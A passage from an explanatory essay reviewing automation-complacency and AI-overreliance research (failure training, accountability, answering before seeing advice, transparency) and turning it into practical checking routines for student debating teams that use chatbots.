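The way a group includes AI in its discussion may affect how much effort members put in. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three ways of bringing a shared AI into a discussion, called roundtable, peripheral and breakout. Discussants with stronger preferences reported less social loafing in the roundtable version, but those with more flexible preferences reported no difference. This is weak evidence about whether teammates check AI output, because it relies on people's reports of their own effort.

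The most encouraging results come from two 2024 experiments that Sankaran and Banerjee cite. Chiang and others used a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions and found that it could help groups rely on AI more appropriately. Lu and others found that people could reduce their overreliance on AI by choosing when to ask a peer for a second opinion. In both experiments, people got another view of the AI's advice after receiving it, whereas the pairs at Gap talked before the AI wrote anything.

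Nobody appears to have tested whether a team's discussion exposes false claims planted in an AI-written debate case. Discussion should expose bad reasoning more often than it exposes invented evidence, because Ana, Ben and Chloe could discuss the Kansas report at length without learning whether it exists.

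## What makes a team check more?

If complacency is why teams don't open their chatbot's sources, whatever makes operators check automated systems more should also work on debaters. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something else, such as difficulty understanding the sources. For example, seeing a chatbot misquote a court judgment won't help a sixth grader who can't understand the judgment.

A remedy that works is weaker evidence of how a team decides what to check than one that fails. Finding an error in a chatbot's work is a good reason to check more, even for a team that was already checking as much as made sense, so an increase in checking doesn't show that the team had been complacent. What people start to check, and what they still ignore, gives a better idea of the cause.

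### Meeting a failure in training

Most people who followed wrong advice in the cockpit and control-room experiments knew that the aid could fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether it helps to experience a failure as well as hear about it. Their 24 participants supervised an earlier version of the life-support system from Manzey's space-capsule experiments. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it might make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly.

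Even after the training, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, according to Manzey and colleagues. These were generally the ones who had been accepting the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. The experiment was small, but Manzey's later one with 88 students had a similar result.

People seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 24 engineering students that the diagnostic aid could fail, then gave them ten faults to practise on. For half the students, the aid did not report two of the ten. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter regularly gave them feedback, so nobody could overlook these failures. In the test afterwards, the aid did not report two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

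| | Warning only | Warning and silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced silent failures watched more closely when no alarm was on, and most of them noticed when the aid missed a fault. The others apparently learned to watch more closely during the test, because far fewer of them overlooked the second silent failure than the first. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the drop from 80% is hard to attribute to chance.

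Neither group became more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses, and both opened about 60% of the relevant readings. On earlier faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of these readings, compared with 49% for students who followed it. Even so, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues note that their group found the reverse in 2006. Trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. Skitka's lesson on the two kinds of error also had a narrow effect, reducing commission errors but not omission errors.

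A team caught citing an invented report might therefore start clicking on links but still not ask which objections its chatbot left out. A coach who wanted students to look for both kinds of error would have to plant them in practice cases, perhaps by adding an invented source to one and removing the strongest objection from another.

These results fit complacency, but they would also fit operators who were being sensible. Trainees who met silent failures had seen the aid miss two faults in ten, so they had better reason to keep watch than the others, who had seen a perfect record. Telling everyone the aid's true failure rate would separate the two explanations here too.

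### Making someone answer for the work

People might also check more if they have to account for what they did. In the glass-cockpit experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, this requirement made no significant difference to how pilots performed. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

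The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, in which case making careless pilots feel accountable would not make them more careful. The pilots' own accounts of their decisions were not very reliable either, because they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. A debater might just as sincerely remember seeing the 12% figure in the Kansas report even if it was not there.

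Accountability did help in a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with an automated aid. The results may differ because an experimenter's demand adds little for professional pilots, who already answer for their passengers' lives, but more for undergraduates, who start with almost nothing at stake in a laboratory.

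In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their work. However, people using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time have frequent reminders to be careful, so the result is weak evidence about whether accountability helps people catch the rare failures of a good aid, where complacency should do the most damage.

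Usually nobody holds debaters accountable for checking their claims, only for winning. A coach could change this by picking three claims at random before a tournament and asking to see the source page for each. If the team then checked far more, the coach would know that the students had been able to check all along, but not whether they had been complacent or had cared only about winning.

### Answering before the AI does

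Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. They then have something to compare the answer with, and can't simply start from it.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants got advice from an AI that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half. They asked only about a quarter of the time. When they did ask, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy was no better. Debaters also tend to turn to a chatbot when they are stuck, which may be when they are least able to judge its reply.

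In another experiment, 86 people had to answer first. They saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own. The table compares the results with those from showing the AI's answer alongside the photographs, as percentages of all pairs.

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 5.58 | 4.01 |
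| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| Correct answers | 92.30 | 93.17 |

People who committed to an answer before seeing the advice changed it in only 43.6% of disagreements, and they accepted correct advice less often than people who saw the advice from the start. The small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but can also make people ignore good advice.

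But these disagreements were a minority of cases. When the AI was right, people's first answers already matched it about 89% of the time, so they rejected fewer of its correct answers overall.

When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice seldom switched to its answer. But in about a quarter of these cases they had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement to prompt a second look. People who saw the advice from the start agreed with wrong answers about 28% of the time, only slightly more often than people made the same mistakes unaided. On this task, then, there was little overreliance for delayed advice to reduce.

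The AI was wrong about only three of the 40 pairs each person saw under each arrangement, so these comparisons are rough. Answering first helped more in Swaroop's experiment, in which people prescribed medicines to aliens under a timer.

A debating team that plans its own arguments before looking at a chatbot's would notice where the two differ, but would miss a popular misconception that appeared in both.

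*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested a more flexible delay with 105 university students working to understand a text. Some students could use generative AI whenever they liked, some could not use it at all, and a program controlled when the rest could use it. The program's designers drew on research into "productive failure", the idea that people learn more from an explanation if they have first struggled with the problem.

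Students whose access the program controlled did better on a later test and judged their own performance more accurately than students with unrestricted access. Knowing how well they understand a text should help debaters decide what to check. But the experiment measured learning, not whether students caught false AI output, so it supports thinking first mainly as a way to prepare for questions.

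### Showing why the AI recommends something

An aid can also show more of the information behind its recommendations, which researchers call transparency. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

Greater transparency made people trust the aid more and made them better at telling good advice from bad. Having only 12 seconds made them worse at telling the two apart, and transparency did not reduce this effect. Reading an explanation also takes time, so the people who most need one may not have time to use it.

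For a debating team, the most useful form of transparency is probably the sentence in a source that supports a claim. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer gives the team more text to check. Adding the supporting sentence to the case days before the tournament would help most, because someone would then have time to read the passage around it.

### Four practices for debating teams

None of these experiments tested anything a debating team does, but four common-sense practices resemble what they tested. The table gives the estimated time each practice would take a team of three with one case, assuming that each speech contains ten claims and that each claim takes two minutes to check.

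| Practice | Time for one case | Closest supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One named checker | 60 minutes for one person | People monitoring a simulated chemical plant checked more when they worked alone than when they had a partner |
| A source for every claim | 90 minutes, or 30 for each speaker | Transparency improved the use of advice in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment |
| Questioning by a teammate | 30 minutes, with two people busy throughout | Trainees who met failures checked more in the experiments by Bahner, Manzey and others |
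| Preparing alone before using AI | 20 minutes for each speaker | Students with controlled access to AI learned more in Rotter and colleagues' experiment |

#### A named checker

Naming a checker would have helped Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each assumed that someone else had opened the Kansas report. But the chemical-plant experiment differs from a debate, because a full check took only two clicks and there were no errors to catch.

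Naming someone the checker is also a form of imposed accountability, which had no measurable effect on the pilots. It would probably work better if the checker had to produce something, such as a list of page numbers. The checker could also open the source and write down the figure it gives before reading what the case claims. Nobody appears to have tested this in debating, but it would make the checker less likely to see only the number the chatbot had led them to expect.

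An hour is a lot to ask of one student. Checking only the four claims that matter most would take eight minutes.

#### A source for every claim

The 90-minute estimate includes an extra minute per claim for copying the supporting sentence into the case. Without that step, the rule would achieve little, because a chatbot can fill a column with links as easily as it wrote the claims. A link that nobody opens is not much better than the word "Verify" next to each instruction, which made no difference to Skitka's students.

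The copied sentence would make later checks much faster. If a teammate could compare it with the claim in ten seconds, checking the chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would be worthwhile if an error wasted a little over four minutes of the team's work, instead of 50. This assumes that the comparison still catches 80% of errors, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the sentence wrongly or out of context.

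This practice has the weakest experimental support of the four. The aid gave Tatasciore and Loft's participants information they could use within seconds, while a debater has to find a source and understand it. A source also doesn't help a debater notice a bad inference or an objection that the case leaves out.

#### Questioning by a teammate

Ten minutes of hostile questions per speech would test whether the speakers can explain their case and give them practice answering without a chatbot. Fitzpatrick remembers students talking their teammates through arguments in much the same way before AI.

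The comparison with failure training is loose, because Bahner's trainees always found out for certain when they had missed a fault. A teammate who has read the same chatbot text may accept a wrong answer. Questions such as "Why would prices fall?" also can't reveal that a report was invented, so the teammate would have to ask to see the page.

A coach could bring the exercise closer to the experiments by changing one figure in each speech and revealing the changes afterwards. This takes a few minutes and guarantees that the team encounters an error. The coach would then need to correct the figures to keep false evidence out of a real debate.

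#### Preparing alone before using AI

In the 30-minute version of Zhi's task, participants with late access to a chatbot worked for 20 minutes before they could use it. Late access worked badly for people who had only ten minutes in all, so working without a chatbot first belongs in advance preparation. Students in the New York league could think through both sides of a topic together. At 20 minutes a topic, three topics would take each student an hour, spread over a month.

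A debater starting from an empty page has less to work with than Zhi's participants did, and a less reliable assistant. Rotter and colleagues also describe research suggesting that an early struggle helps learners only if it does not overwhelm them and make them give up. Twenty minutes alone with strict scrutiny might overwhelm a sixth grader. A few questions from a coach, such as who should decide whether a law is fair, would give the student somewhere to start.

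A team with 40 minutes for a case could spend 20 thinking without AI, 8 checking its four most important claims and 12 on questions. Most of the case would remain unchecked, but the team would know whether its main argument has any basis in fact.

### Does losing a round teach a team to check?

Debates already contain something like failure training. Opponents ask questions, and a speaker who cites a false statistic may have to admit in front of a judge that nobody on the team has read the cited report. Device bans make that admission harder to avoid because the speaker can't look for an answer online.

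A team caught out by an unchecked AI error in the first round of a tournament can't save that argument, but the experience could help it in the second round. Most of Bahner's warned students missed the first silent failure but did much better on the second, even though both came during the test itself. Manzey's students kept checking carefully for the rest of a two-hour session after one early failure.

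The bigger problem is that opponents miss most false claims, or so it seems reasonable to assume. Suppose they expose one in ten, and a team uses one false statistic in each of four rounds. Its chance of being caught at least once is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. On average, the team would debate ten rounds before anyone caught it. Meanwhile, each untroubled round could add to its learned carelessness.

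Chatbots may make this worse if, as Fitzpatrick believes, they give many schools the same evidence. Students in his league prepare both sides, so an opponent may have the same statistic in their file for the other side. They might dispute what it proves, but they have little reason to suspect that it is false, and some reason not to check because they may want to use it themselves.

Feedback from a debate is also hard to interpret. Bahner's trainees learned exactly which faults they had missed, but a speaker who stumbles over a question may conclude that they were nervous, that the question was unfair or that they need a smoother answer. If the team loses, the judge may have decided for other reasons. Even a correct lesson can be too narrow, as the trainees' lessons were. Most questions test whether a speaker can explain an argument, so a team could respond by rehearsing its explanations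 without ever opening a source.

Teams could learn more from being questioned by noting every claim that an opponent challenged and looking it up before the next round. Looking up three challenged claims would take about six minutes. Looking up one unchallenged claim would take another two, and is the only way the team would discover a mistake that its opponents and the judge also missed.
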